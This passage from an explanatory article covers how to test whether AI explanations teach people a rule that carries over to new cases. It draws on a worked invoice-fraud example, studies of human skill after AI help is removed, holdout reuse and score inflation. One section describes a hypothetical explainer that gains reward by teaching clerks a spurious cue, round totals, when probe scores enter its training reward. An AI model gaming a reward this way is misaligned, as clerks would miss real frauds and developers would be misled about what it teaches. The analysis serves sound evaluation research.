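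Education trials are closer to the invoice test. In *Heterogeneity of item-treatment interactions masks complexity and generalizability in randomized controlled trials*, Ahmed, Bertling and colleagues (2023) examined 15 of them, with more than seven million answers from pupils in low- and middle-income countries. In the most extreme case, a single question accounted for nearly 40% of the measured effect. Among the trials with significant effects, 41% had results compatible with no effect once the analysis allowed for variation between questions. A researcher with 20 probe items should at least drop each one in turn and check whether the conclusion still holds.

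The effect on the next invoice can also differ from the average. *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Item-Level Outcome Data* (Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues, 2024) recommends reporting the range of effects expected on untested items of the same kind. If the average effect on near probes is 13 points and the standard deviation of the effect between invoices is 10, about 95% of similar invoices would have effects between −7 and 33 points. The explanations would lower accuracy on roughly one invoice in ten.

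The retained share is subject to all of this uncertainty. With 206 people per group, 20 items of each type, and the same assumptions about how much people and invoices vary, the 95% interval around 72% runs from roughly 40% to over 100%. That is too wide to tell whether clerks lost most of the effect or none of it.

No formula for statistical power covers every design, so many researchers simulate the whole experiment a few hundred times and count how often the analysis detects the effect. *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models* describes software for this and recommends reporting every assumption used, including the number of items.

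### Patterns of results and the next test

The table lists patterns in the explanation effect, the most likely reading of each, and a test that could confirm it.

| Pattern | Likely reading | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| Large while explanations are on the screen, near zero on ordinary items in the unaided test | Answer leakage | Have people guess the verdicts from the explanations alone |
| Large on the returning taught invoices, near zero on new ones | Memorising | Change one fact in each taught invoice so that the verdict flips |
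| Large on ordinary items, zero or negative where a known cue misleads | A shortcut shared by the taught and ordinary items | Reverse only that cue and leave everything else the same |
| Large on ordinary and near items, near zero on far ones | A rule that clerks hold but don't recognise as relevant | Give both groups a vague hint |
| Positive on items that follow the rule, negative on exceptions | Overgeneralization | State the rule's limits in the explanations and test new exceptions |
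| Near zero, with both groups close to chance | Floor effect | Give the items to people who were told the rule |
| Near zero, with both groups close to 100% | Ceiling effect | Use items that the control group gets right about 60% of the time |

For the memorising test, the researcher could keep a fraudulent invoice's supplier, story and amount but make the account six years old. A clerk who learned the rule will approve the invoice, while one who remembers the supplier as fraudulent will reject it.

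The same results can have more than one explanation. In the worked example, the effect is large on ordinary and near items but only 2 points on far ones. This suggests that clerks didn't recognise refund requests as a case for the rule, but it could also be a floor effect, since the two groups scored only 55% and 57% on those items. The researcher should first test people who already know the rule, because that result determines whether the other follow-ups are worth running. If these people score 59% on the refund requests, no explanation of the rule could have produced much of an effect, and the items need replacing. If they score 85%, there was plenty of room for an effect, and the researcher should try the hint next.

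An effect of almost exactly zero is not evidence that clerks lack the rule. When Bauernschmidt repeated the fortress and tumour experiment, people who read the story but got no hint did no better than people who never read it.

Opposite effects can also cancel out. If the explanations raise accuracy by 15 points on frauds and lower it by 15 on genuine requests, the average change is zero, although the clerks have become much more suspicious. The researcher should look at frauds and genuine requests separately before concluding that the explanations had no effect.

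### A new pool of people

The explainer may have adapted to the people whose decisions shaped it as well as to the items. Shu and colleagues based its reward on decisions by visitors to a public research website, collected no demographic information about them, and recruited trial participants from the same population. A phrase such as "carefully balanced" may suggest machine-written text to those visitors but mean nothing in particular to a schoolteacher checking essays. New visitors to the same website would share the association, so testing on them can't reveal the problem.

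Developers need a second kind of held-out set, a new pool of people, if they tuned an explainer on one pool and want to claim that it works for others. Nobody should have used the new pool's decisions to train the explainer, choose between versions of it or pilot the items. The new pool also needs its own control group. Experienced clerks might score 80% with explanations, compared with 78% in the original pool, but if they score 75% without explanations, the effect is only 5 points.

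Testing both pools on both kinds of item shows where the effect is lost. Suppose the explanation effects are as follows.

| | Ordinary items | Near probes | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool used for tuning | 18 points | 13 points | 72% |
| New pool | 9 points | 6 points | 67% |

The effect shrinks by about the same proportion in both pools when the items are new, but on ordinary items it is half as large for the new clerks. The new clerks learned less, but what they learned seems to carry over well enough. The developer should look at the wording of the explanations before changing the rule or the choice of taught invoices.

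Comparing pools takes more people than comparing item types, because each person belongs to only one pool, so differences in ability don't cancel out. If overall accuracy has a variance of 0.01 across people and each person judges 20 items, detecting a 9-point difference between the pools' effects takes about 83 people in each of the four groups. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 269 per group.

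A difference between pools can also be an artifact of the items. If the explanations help mainly with easy invoices, experienced clerks gain little because they already get those right. A model that assumes the same effect on every item will then make the explanations look less effective for experienced people. The simulations based on depression questionnaires produced false differences of this kind, which disappeared once the model let the effect vary by item.

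Testing one new pool of clerks from a single company is not enough to show that an explainer works for invoice clerks in general, because clerks at the same company share a manager, suppliers and habits of checking. Judd and colleagues give a similar example of patients who share a therapist. It would be better to test 40 clerks at each of ten companies than 400 at one, and to include the company as a further source of variation in the statistical model.

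## What people have kept after AI help was removed

Researchers have already run parts of this comparison. In most of the experiments below, people read AI explanations or used an AI assistant, then worked on new items without help. A developer can judge a new explainer against these results. But results from explanations and from general AI assistants aren't interchangeable, because an assistant can give a solution without explaining it.

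### Explanations with and without a recommendation

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) asked people which of two pictured meals contained more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. Each question depended on a single fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up in three questions, with different meals each time. Participants answered the first question alone, the second with some form of help, and the third alone again.

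The facts were randomly split into three groups. For the first group, a simulated AI that was always right helped people. For the second, people answered and then learned only whether they were right (simple feedback). For the third, they got the same feedback plus an explanation. Every participant saw facts from all three groups, so each comparison used the same people's results.

The AI helped in a different way in each of three experiments. The scores are normalized gains, as in Macina and colleagues' study of maths tutors, except that a fall in accuracy is divided by the starting score.

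| Form of AI help | People | Gain with the help | Gain afterwards | Gain afterwards, simple feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 |
| Own decision first, then recommendation and explanation | 268 | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 |

All three forms helped people choose the right meal at the time. But only the explanation without a recommendation left them significantly better than simple feedback did. A repeat of the third experiment with new participants gave the same pattern. (The paper gives its size as 270 in some places and 300 in others.)

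The right baseline is the last column, not zero. With eight facts split into three groups, each person had only two or three questions per group, and the formula weights rises and falls differently. On two questions, going from one right answer to two counts as +1, while going from two to one counts as −0.5. Someone with a steady 70% chance of getting each of two questions right would therefore show an average gain of 0.08 without learning anything.

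The difference between 0.342 and 0.206 doesn't establish that the recommendation got in the way of learning, because none of these experiments randomly assigned people to get an explanation with a recommendation or the same explanation without one. The figures come from different experiments, and the first experiment used mostly volunteers while the third used mostly paid workers. Recruitment probably doesn't explain the difference, since the repeat used only volunteers and reached the same conclusions.

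Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people learn when they have to work out for themselves which answer an explanation supports. They didn't measure how hard anyone thought, and one of their own results fits the idea poorly. When people answered, learned whether they were right and then read the explanation, they gained 0.320 to 0.354, although they had nothing left to work out. People who got AI help in the second experiment also answered first and read the explanation afterwards, yet they learned no more than from simple feedback. One possible reason, according to the paper, is that people study feedback on their answer more carefully than optional advice from an AI.

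Deciding on each invoice before reading its explanation may therefore not be enough for clerks to learn. They may also need to know which verdict was correct.

Even without a recommendation, the explanation nearly gave the answer away. If the explanation is that avocados are fatty and only one of the meals contains avocado, the choice is easy. But people also did better later, without the explanation, so such hints didn't prevent learning. The screen design may also have contributed to the good result, because green arrows pointed to the explanation in this condition and to the recommended answer in the other two AI conditions.

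People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from the explanation alone (0.388) than others did (0.255). People may also have learned only to "pick the avocado", which would have worked as well as knowing about fat if the avocado meal was the right answer all three times. A question to test this could compare a salad with one slice of avocado to a plate of fried chicken, or ask which of two meals has more protein.

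### Explanations that address a likely mistake

The wording of an explanation can matter even when the recommendation stays the same. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) had people choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor group activities. The AI suggests pilates.

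A one-sided explanation lists everything that makes pilates suitable for Natalie. A contrastive explanation mentions that many people would choose resistance training and explains why that would improve her flexibility less. The researchers predicted what people would choose using a scoring model fitted to laypeople's earlier choices. A second model, fitted to an expert's choices, supplied the correct answers.

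Participants judged five characters alone, then 14 with their assigned form of help, and finally five new ones alone. The AI was right about 10 of the 14. The table gives accuracy on the last five, adjusted for accuracy on the first five.

| Help with the 14 characters in the middle | Correct afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a randomly chosen exercise | 41% |
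| Contrast with the person's own earlier choice | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted common choice | 47% |

The 8-point advantage of the last form over one-sided explanations was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but it amounts to less than half a question per person. The contrast with people's own choices did not do significantly better than one-sided explanations, even though it addressed each person's actual mistake. In that condition, the AI gave its advice after the decision, as in the unsuccessful second experiment on meals.

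The comparison with no AI is less reliable. The reported statistics imply that only 87 of the 628 people analysed worked without AI, compared with 125 to 146 in each of the other groups. Buçinca and colleagues had excluded 172 of the 800 people they recruited, and some of their exclusion rules applied only to the groups with AI. The study also had no group that saw recommendations without explanations, so the 15-point difference between 32% and 47% may include learning from both.

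The new characters came from the same generator as the others, so this was an ordinary held-out test. In every explanation built on the predicted common choice, the AI rejected the exercise that "many people" would pick. The test therefore doesn't rule out that readers learned only to distrust the popular answer, rather than how to weigh flexibility against strength.

The two scoring models would make this easy to test, because the researchers could generate some characters for whom the expert and the laypeople choose the same exercise and others for whom they choose differently. Someone who had learned only to avoid the popular choice would do badly on the first kind, while someone who had learned the expert's priorities would do well on both.

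### What people keep after using an AI assistant

Explanations taught people something in both of these studies, at least under some conditions, but the results for general AI help are less encouraging. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) let some participants use a chat assistant built on GPT-5 while others worked alone. The assistant already had the solution to each problem, so participants could get it just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems of a similar kind.

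| Task | People analysed | Correct after AI help | Correct after working alone | Skipped after AI help | Skipped after working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row overstates the harm. The researchers recruited 354 people and excluded those who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. People with the assistant could reach three by asking it for answers. Partly for this reason, the assisted group lost 3% of its members while the other group lost 26%, which probably left more weak students in the assisted group.

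The second experiment used an unaided pretest to decide whom to exclude, and both groups then lost about 12% of their participants. The difference in accuracy shrank from 17 points to 6 but was still significant (p = 0.019), while the difference in skipping was not. The 6 points is therefore the better single estimate of how much this kind of help with fractions lowers unaided accuracy.

Even that figure may only mean that the assisted group learned less, not that anyone's ability declined. People who worked alone practised on 11 problems and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. Those with the assistant made fewer mistakes during practice, so they saw fewer corrections. The experiment therefore compares AI help with practice and feedback, which is a demanding comparison.

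Motivation could also explain part of the gap. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, and a skipped problem counted as unsolved. Some people who had been getting instant answers may have been able to solve the last problems but unwilling to try. Paying for correct answers in the unaided test could help separate skill from willingness.

In the second experiment, people who mostly asked the assistant for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. But people chose how to use the assistant. Participants who had it but reported never using it solved 89%, compared with 77% for people who worked alone, although they had received no more help. Much of the difference between users may therefore come from differences between the people themselves, even though their pretest scores were similar.

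Research in schools supports the same conclusion. According to Liu, Christian and colleagues, Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that help from GPT-4 during maths practice lowered high-school students' later performance without it. A version designed to guide students instead of just answering prevented part of the harm.

#### Help that people had to pay for

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), people solved puzzles by putting six objects in an order that satisfied five logical constraints. They first worked alone, then spent 20 minutes on puzzles during which some of them could request help, and finally worked alone again. Each request revealed the correct position of one object, without explanation, and deducted a fraction of a point.

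Wu and colleagues measured how many objects people placed correctly per minute. From the first phase to the last, the rate rose by 1.95 among people who never had access to help, 1.66 when help was expensive and 1.32 when it was cheap. One would expect this order if help replaced practice, but the evidence is weak. With about 40 people per group, a standard two-sided test of the largest difference would give a p-value of about 0.20.

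The clearest difference was in speed. Without help, people who had been able to buy it cheaply took an average of 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for those who never had access. The two groups were about equally accurate. Comparisons between people who did and didn't request help are harder to interpret, because weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

This study also shows how an ordinary held-out test can contain a shortcut. Some objects carried visual marks that tended to go with particular positions, and participants could learn to use them. People who never requested help nearly doubled their speed, from 2.03 to 3.86 correct objects per minute. They may have become better at logic or noticed the marks. Moving the marks to other positions in some of the final puzzles would make people who relied on them slow down or make mistakes.

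#### Help from a coach that knew the best move

In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had participants play the end of a game of Othello, in which two players compete to have more discs on a board of 64 squares. One group could chat with an AI coach that had access to the best next move. Both groups then played two new positions alone. The researchers chose positions that called for similar strategy, such as resisting moves that capture many discs at once, but had a different best first move.

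While the coach was available, the 111 people with access finished with an average of 27.26 discs, compared with 21.52 for the 100 people without it. On the new positions, the coached group was ahead by only 0.25 discs, with a 95% interval from −0.58 to 1.09. The coach therefore added almost six discs while people had access to it, and any lasting benefit was probably no more than about one disc.

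This result shows little evidence of learning, but it doesn't show the harm seen with fractions either. One position may have been too little practice for anyone to learn from. The coached group still rated its success on the new positions higher than the other group rated its own (2.95 against 2.51), which is another reason not to measure learning by people's impressions.

Players who often explained their own thinking to the coach did better after coaching ended (a correlation of 0.36). Players who often asked for the best move did better during coaching (0.38) but worse afterwards (−0.22). Li, Bianchi and colleagues found similar patterns among 139 people who played Connect Four, though that experiment had no group without AI. They didn't tell players how to talk to the coach, so these correlations don't show that thinking aloud would help a player who normally just asks for a move.

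They did test whether the way players ask changes the AI's answers. The AI gave more direct answers when they rewrote players' messages as direct requests for the next move, and described the board more when the rewritten messages asked about the previous move. A researcher could randomly assign people to one way of asking and see whether it affects their later play.

### Understanding carried to a related task

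Someone who understands an AI's estimates of heart disease risk might be able to predict its estimates of diabetes risk. In *Transferable XAI*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026) tried to help people do this. They also used pairs of tasks about air pollution.

Their explanations describe the AI's estimate as a sum:

estimate = average estimate + sum of [weight × (person's value − average value)]

The weights show how much each factor, such as age or blood sugar, raises or lowers the estimated risk. For a second disease, the new method gives a multiplier for each weight:

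new weight = multiplier × old weight

If chest pain adds 10 points to the estimated risk of heart disease and its multiplier for diabetes is 0.2, it adds 2 points to the estimated risk of diabetes. The method keeps as many multipliers as possible close to 1, so people have only a few differences to remember.

Wang, Zhang and Lim compared explaining how the weights changed between two tasks with showing separate weights for the second task, showing the first task's weights, and not explaining the second task. People who learned how the weights changed were best at predicting the AI's estimates, remembering the weights and describing how the two tasks were related. They also found the explanations more demanding.

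This result supports explaining how a new task differs from a familiar one. It isn't evidence that people carry an explanation over on their own, because the successful group received an explanation of the second task too. The results from people who received none are closer to a test of transfer, although those people saw the AI's actual estimate after every attempt and could learn from it.

The participants also had to match the AI's estimates, including any mistakes. To test a taught rule this way, a researcher would give explanations only for heart disease, then have people judge patients' actual diabetes risk without explanations or feedback.

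### Unfamiliar cases with the AI still present

The study by Liu, Lai and Tan did use shifted items, in this case defendants younger than the familiar ones. But the AI still gave its prediction on every item, so the researchers measured the accuracy of people and the AI together. People with the AI tended to do worse than the AI alone on familiar defendants, and occasionally did slightly better than it on the younger ones.

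That doesn't show that the explanations taught people anything about reoffending. The AI was less accurate on the shifted cases, which made it easier to outperform. People were also less likely to follow its mistakes there, perhaps because of their existing beliefs about young defendants.

The same study found that interactive explanations, which let people change a defendant's details and see how the prediction changed, made the AI seem more useful but didn't reliably improve decisions. People who used them were more likely to name age and race as important and less likely to name the features that mattered most to the AI's prediction. A test without the AI might have shown whether they kept that mistaken idea.

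### How rarely researchers study learning

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI. Only 10 gave participants the correct answers during the main task, and none compared people who received them with people who didn't. Of those 10, only three looked at how people's use of the AI changed over the session. Studies typically had a single session, and the median number of items was 30. The review didn't count how many studies tested people after removing the AI or changed the kind of item, so it can't show how rare such tests are, though researchers who don't expect people to learn have little reason to run them.

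Their analysis also suggests that feedback could change whether explanations help. They compared people working with AI against the better of the people alone or the AI alone. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations (95% interval 0.11 to 0.48). With both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30, though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Only four of the studies had both, and they differed from the rest in many other ways, so an experiment that varies feedback directly is still needed.

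Five of the studies described here took the AI away and then tested people on new items. Two of them were about explanations and three about general AI help. None scored new combinations of familiar features separately, chose items because a shortcut fails on them, or tested people in a different domain or format. The board-game study came closest to a probe set, because its new positions had different best moves. All five tested people in the same session, so none can show what remained a week later. (In the trial of hints for Reddit posts, the hints never left the screen.)

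The results on explanations suggest how large a future study would have to be. If a new explainer beats an ordinary one by 8 points on unaided held-out items, as the best contrastive explanations did, but by only 4 points on probe items, the study has to detect that 4-point drop. Under the assumptions used earlier for the invoices, this takes about 322 people per group if each person judges 20 items of each type, and about 1,000 per group if each judges only five. The exercise study had five test items and at most 146 people in a group, so adding a few probe items would probably not have been enough to tell a rule from a shortcut that works half the time.

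## Keeping the test items from becoming what is taught

A probe set takes a lot of work to write and check, and a fair test of one explainer can take hundreds of people per group, so a developer will want to reuse the same items for the next version. But reuse can raise the score on those items without clerks learning any more of the rule.

Test items most directly become what is taught when the probe score is part of the explainer's training reward. Suppose the calm frauds used to compute the reward all happen to demand a round number of pounds. An explainer that points out round totals will earn a high reward, but clerks who learn to look for them will miss the next fraud, which is for £4,812.60. A rewarded score can also stop being informative even when the test items have no such flaw. For example, the simulated student's scores on new maths problems barely differed between tutors that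 taught very differently.

A developer can also keep the probe items out of training and use them only to choose between finished explainers. Choosing this way favours explainers that scored well by chance as well as those that teach well.

Finally, the people who design explainers can learn what the probe items have in common. If a published probe set consists of refund requests and calm frauds, a developer may, without cheating, instruct the explainer to mention bank cards and warn clerks about polite wording. Items chosen because one shortcut fails on them lose their value especially fast, since a warning against that shortcut may be enough for clerks to pass.

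### Choosing the best of 20 explainers

Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of an explainer that are all equally good. Each version's probe score has a standard error of 2 points, which takes about 54 people per version if each judges 20 items and people vary as much as assumed earlier. The scores will differ by chance, and the developer picks the highest. On average, the highest of 20 random draws from a normal distribution lies 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so

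apparent gain = 1.87 × 2 = 3.7 points

The chosen version seems to be 3.7 points better than the average one, but the whole difference is luck. This false gain grows with the number of versions, though more and more slowly.

| Equally good versions compared | Average apparent gain of the best |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |

Choosing by probe score is still worthwhile if the versions really differ. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the top version of 20 will score about 5.3 points above average on the probe, but its true score will be about 2.6 points above average. The developer would find a better explainer but overstate its advantage by a factor of two.

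Testing the winning explainer on new clerks removes luck due to the first group of clerks, but not luck due to the items. Suppose each explainer's effect varies between invoices with a standard deviation of 10 points, and different explainers suit different invoices. Its average over 20 invoices then has a standard error of 2.2 points, even with unlimited clerks, and the top scorer among 20 equally good explainers would appear, on average, 4.2 points better than it is. An unbiased estimate of the winner's effect therefore needs both new clerks and new items.

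### Getting many answers from one hidden set

Computer scientists have looked for ways to use one hidden dataset many times without being misled. *The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a method in which the analyst explores one dataset freely while a program controls access to a second one from the same source. Each time the analyst asks a question, such as how accurate a model is, the program takes these steps.

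1. It computes the answer on both datasets.
2. It compares the difference between the two answers with a threshold, after adding a little random noise.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the answer from the open dataset. The analyst learns almost nothing about the hidden one.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the hidden dataset's answer with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
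5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 3 points and an explainer's effect is 12 points on the open probes and 11 on the hidden ones. The program returns 12. After more tuning, the effect rises to 18 points on the open probes but stays at 11 on the hidden ones. The program might now return 11.6, from which the developer can tell that the improvement was specific to the open probes.

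The method guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is close to the true value in the population the data came from, even if the analyst bases each question on earlier answers. The hidden set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of questions, although it must grow faster with the number of times the program finds a large difference. In one demonstration, the labels to be predicted were random, so no model could truly be right more than half of the time. An analyst who kept consulting an ordinary hidden set of 10,000 examples ended up with a model that scored over 60% on it, a false success that did not occur with the guarded set.

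Blum and Hardt (2015) point out in *The Ladder* that when competitors submit models and see their scores on a public leaderboard, the scores alone can reveal the answers. A competitor can submit many sets of random guesses, keep those that score above 50%, and combine them by majority vote. The combined guesses rise on the leaderboard even though the competitor has learned nothing about the subject.

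Their remedy is to publish a new score only when it beats the best published score by more than a set step, and to round it to a multiple of that step. Otherwise, the leaderboard repeats the old best score. The table shows this for a step of 2 points.

| Version | Score on the hidden set | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 66.7% | 66% |
| B | 67.5% | 66% |
| C | 69.3% | 70% |
| D | 64.0% | 70% |

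The developer can't tell whether version B was slightly better than A, or whether D was worse than C, and so can't exploit small differences. This lets Blum and Hardt guarantee that the best published score stays close to the true score of the best submission so far, though they guarantee nothing about the other submissions.

Both methods suit large datasets that a computer can score at no cost. Testing a new explainer means recruiting new clerks, whose answers add noise of their own. The number of items is also a problem. Even if the developer fixed all 20 questions in advance, a standard worst-case formula gives this margin of error for *n* items, with 95% confidence that all 20 answers fall within it:

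margin = √(ln(2 × 20 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (2 × *n*))

The error bound is 1.8 points for 10,000 items but 13 points for 200. Actual errors would usually be smaller, but a 13-point bound is too loose to guarantee detecting an 8-point effect. Questions that depend on earlier answers need even more data.

The Ladder has a similar difficulty. A step of 2 points wouldn't stop the false gain of 3.7 points in the example above. A step of 6 points would stop most false gains, but it would also usually hide a real improvement of 4 points. With small human samples, a developer can still limit what each answer reveals, but has to rely mainly on asking few questions.

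### What reuse has done to AI benchmarks

Evidence from machine learning is more reassuring than this arithmetic might suggest. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers had used for years. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs, but models that did better on the old set also did better on the new one, by an even larger margin. They attributed the drop in accuracy to the new photographs being slightly harder, rather than to researchers having tuned their models to the old ones. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues examined more than 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial harm from reusing test sets.

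The size of these test sets is part of the explanation. The old ImageNet set has 50,000 photographs, so the score of a model that is right 75% of the time has a standard error of only 0.2 points. Choosing the best of 20 equally accurate models would add about 0.4 points to the reported score. With a probe set of 20 or 200 items, both the standard error and the inflation from choosing the best score would be much larger.

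Harm is also more likely when test items, or close copies, get into a model's training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote new problems to match a popular public set. Some model families consistently scored lower on the new problems, by up to 8 points, but many of the best models scored almost as well as before.

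Publishing only the best of several results can inflate a score even when the test items are new. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, people vote for the better of two models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some companies could test several models privately and publish only the best result, and that Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 models were equally good, the best would score about two standard errors above the average by luck alone.

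### How schools teach to a test

Schools provide the best-documented case of people learning from a reused test. This case is closer to that of the clerks because the learners are human. Many American states have rewarded or penalised schools according to pupils' scores. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) describes the *score inflation* that can follow, when scores rise by more than pupils' mastery of the subject.

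Researchers usually look for score inflation by comparing the state's test with one that teachers have little reason to prepare for. In the early 1990s, Kentucky introduced a test with financial rewards and sanctions. Koretz (2015) reports in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* that fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on Kentucky's test in two years, but not at all on the national test. The law required Kentucky's test to follow the national test's framework, so a difference in intended content is unlikely to explain the gap.

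Koretz and Béguin distinguish two practices that inflate scores. *Reallocation* means spending more time on topics the test emphasises and less on other topics that matter. *Coaching* means teaching details of the test that don't matter for the subject. For example, questions on the Pythagorean theorem usually have whole-number answers, so one preparation book advised pupils to memorise the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A pupil who sees a right-angled triangle with short sides of 3 and 4 can then answer "5" without knowing the theorem.

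An item with a non-integer answer exposes this. If the two short sides are 3 and 5, the third is √34, or about 5.8. The memorised ratio would give 4, which can't be right because the third side is opposite the right angle and so must be the longest.

Such patterns are common. Koretz describes five New York questions about comparing numbers in scientific notation. Four of them asked for the largest of four numbers, all written as powers of ten. A teacher could tell pupils to pick the number with the biggest exponent, and to break ties using the number in front, without explaining what either one means.

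#### Effective test weight

To make the idea of reallocation precise, Koretz and Béguin define the *effective test weight* of a skill as how much the total score changes when performance on that skill changes slightly:

effective test weight = change in total score ÷ change in performance on the skill

They compare a skill's effective weight with the weight it should have, given what people want to conclude from the score. Suppose a company cares equally about refund requests, expense claims and email threads, but its 20 probe items are 16 refund requests, four expense claims and no email threads. The effective weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, although each should be about 0.33.

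Clerks start at 60% accuracy on all three. A new explainer writes more about refunds and nothing about email threads, so accuracy rises to 80% on refunds and falls to 40% on email threads. The probe score rises by 0.8 × 20 = 16 points, but average accuracy across the three kinds is still 60%.

In this example, each separate figure is correct, and the total is misleading only because of the weights. Coaching is worse because it also distorts the separate figures. If every fraudulent refund request in the set is for a round sum and clerks learn to notice that, the 80% overstates how well they judge refunds.

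#### Audit items

Koretz and Béguin propose mixing *audit items* into the ordinary test. A *content audit item* covers something important that the test has left out, such as an email thread. A *style audit item* covers a familiar topic but presents it differently from the usual questions, such as a triangle with a non-integer side or a fraudulent refund request for £643.27. If people do much worse on audit items than on the usual ones, their scores may be inflated.

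The difference doesn't prove inflation, because the audit items might be harder. The best solution is to include them from the first year, before anyone has prepared, and see whether the difference grows. But predictable patterns in the test may become visible only after several years. Audit items added later can show whether inflation is greater in some schools than in others, but not how much had already built up.

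### Three trials in New York

Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, tried this with New York State's maths tests in grades four, seven and eight. They already had good reason to believe the scores were inflated. Over the first three years of the testing programme, the average eighth-grade score had risen nearly seven times as much as the state's score on the national test over a similar period. The trials therefore tested whether audit items could detect inflation, not whether it existed.

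In the first trial, the researchers added six audit items to versions of a practice test that had no consequences for pupils. In the second, they added up to four items to versions of the real test. In the third, they used items the state had introduced to cover topics it had never tested before.

They couldn't interpret the difference in scores between ordinary and audit items on its own, because nobody knew how hard the audit items would have been without test preparation. Instead, they compared that difference across pupils. Schools gain most when a pupil who narrowly missed the "proficient" level one year reaches it the next, so teachers have a strong incentive to coach these pupils. If audit items detect coaching, these pupils' scores should drop more from ordinary to audit items than other pupils' scores do.

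This happened in fourth grade on all seven versions of the test that were reliable enough to analyse, and the result was statistically significant every time. It also happened in seventh grade on both usable versions. The eighth-grade results were mixed. In the second trial, one version showed the expected pattern and the other showed essentially no difference, while the two usable versions from the first trial showed no clear pattern. Results for pupils from poor families were weaker and less consistent throughout.

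The researchers also had to drop nearly half the versions because the difference between a pupil's two scores was almost pure noise. They blame the small number of audit items more than the number of pupils. On most seventh-grade versions, the audit items were barely harder than the ordinary ones, which suggests they didn't work as audits. The researchers had kept some audit items very similar to ordinary ones to avoid irrelevant differences, and may have made them too similar. By the third trial, the state also seems to have made its eighth-grade test less predictable, which left less for an audit to detect.

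The fourth-grade result is encouraging, but coaching may not be its only cause. The analysis adjusted for family income and ethnicity but not for pupils' overall ability. Even without coaching, pupils just below the pass mark could lose more points on slightly harder questions than very strong pupils, who get nearly everything right. Randomly assigning clerks to explainers can avoid this ambiguity in the invoice test.

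### Disagreement about the cause and the cure

Some critics reject the idea that pressure to raise scores inflates them. Phelps argues in *Source of Lake Wobegon* that lax security inflates scores whether or not a test has consequences, and that the studies attributing inflation to high stakes left out important variables. One of Koretz's own examples partly fits this view. The first study to identify inflation found third-grade maths scores inflated by half a school year in a district where teachers felt pressure but faced no formal sanctions.

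If Phelps is right, keeping the items secret should be enough to protect a probe set. Koretz replies in effect that it isn't, because secret items usually resemble the public ones, so preparing for the public ones raises scores on both. A researcher could test this by giving clerks some secret items that follow the old patterns and some that break them. If a newly tuned explainer helps clerks only with the items that follow the patterns, secrecy was not enough.

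Inflation also doesn't appear everywhere. Koretz describes differences between state and national trends as common but not universal, so a developer should measure inflation on the probe set rather than assume it.

Sinharay, Haberman and Zwick (2010) devote *Issues With Self-Monitoring Assessments* to problems with the audit-item proposal. Koretz acknowledges that the extra items lengthen the test, that a short audit gives unreliable estimates, and that more varied items may make school rankings less stable. Koretz and Béguin add that audits face a political obstacle, because everyone involved wants scores to rise and an audit can only leave the gains unchanged or shrink them. They suggest that an independent body may have to run the audit. A company that audits its own explainer has a similar incentive, so it may also need an independent auditor.

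### Whether transfer items belong in the reward

A reward based only on ordinary invoices can't favour teaching the rule over teaching clerks to look for urgent wording, because both lead to the same decisions. If the reward also includes calm frauds and urgent genuine invoices, an explainer that teaches clerks to look for urgency loses points, which is a strong reason to train on transfer items.

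The economist Eric Hanushek, whom Koretz quotes, similarly suggested that even teaching to the test could be productive if the question bank were large enough to cover everything pupils should know. A developer could try to write enough varied invoices, refunds and claims that learning the rule is the easiest way to do well on all of them.

Once the explainer has trained on calm frauds, a good score on more calm frauds shows only that it can teach people to handle a kind of item it has practised on, not that its explanations carry over to unexpected changes. If the training uses a simulated recipient, part of the reward may also reflect the simulated recipient's mistakes, because its predictions are least reliable on shifted items.

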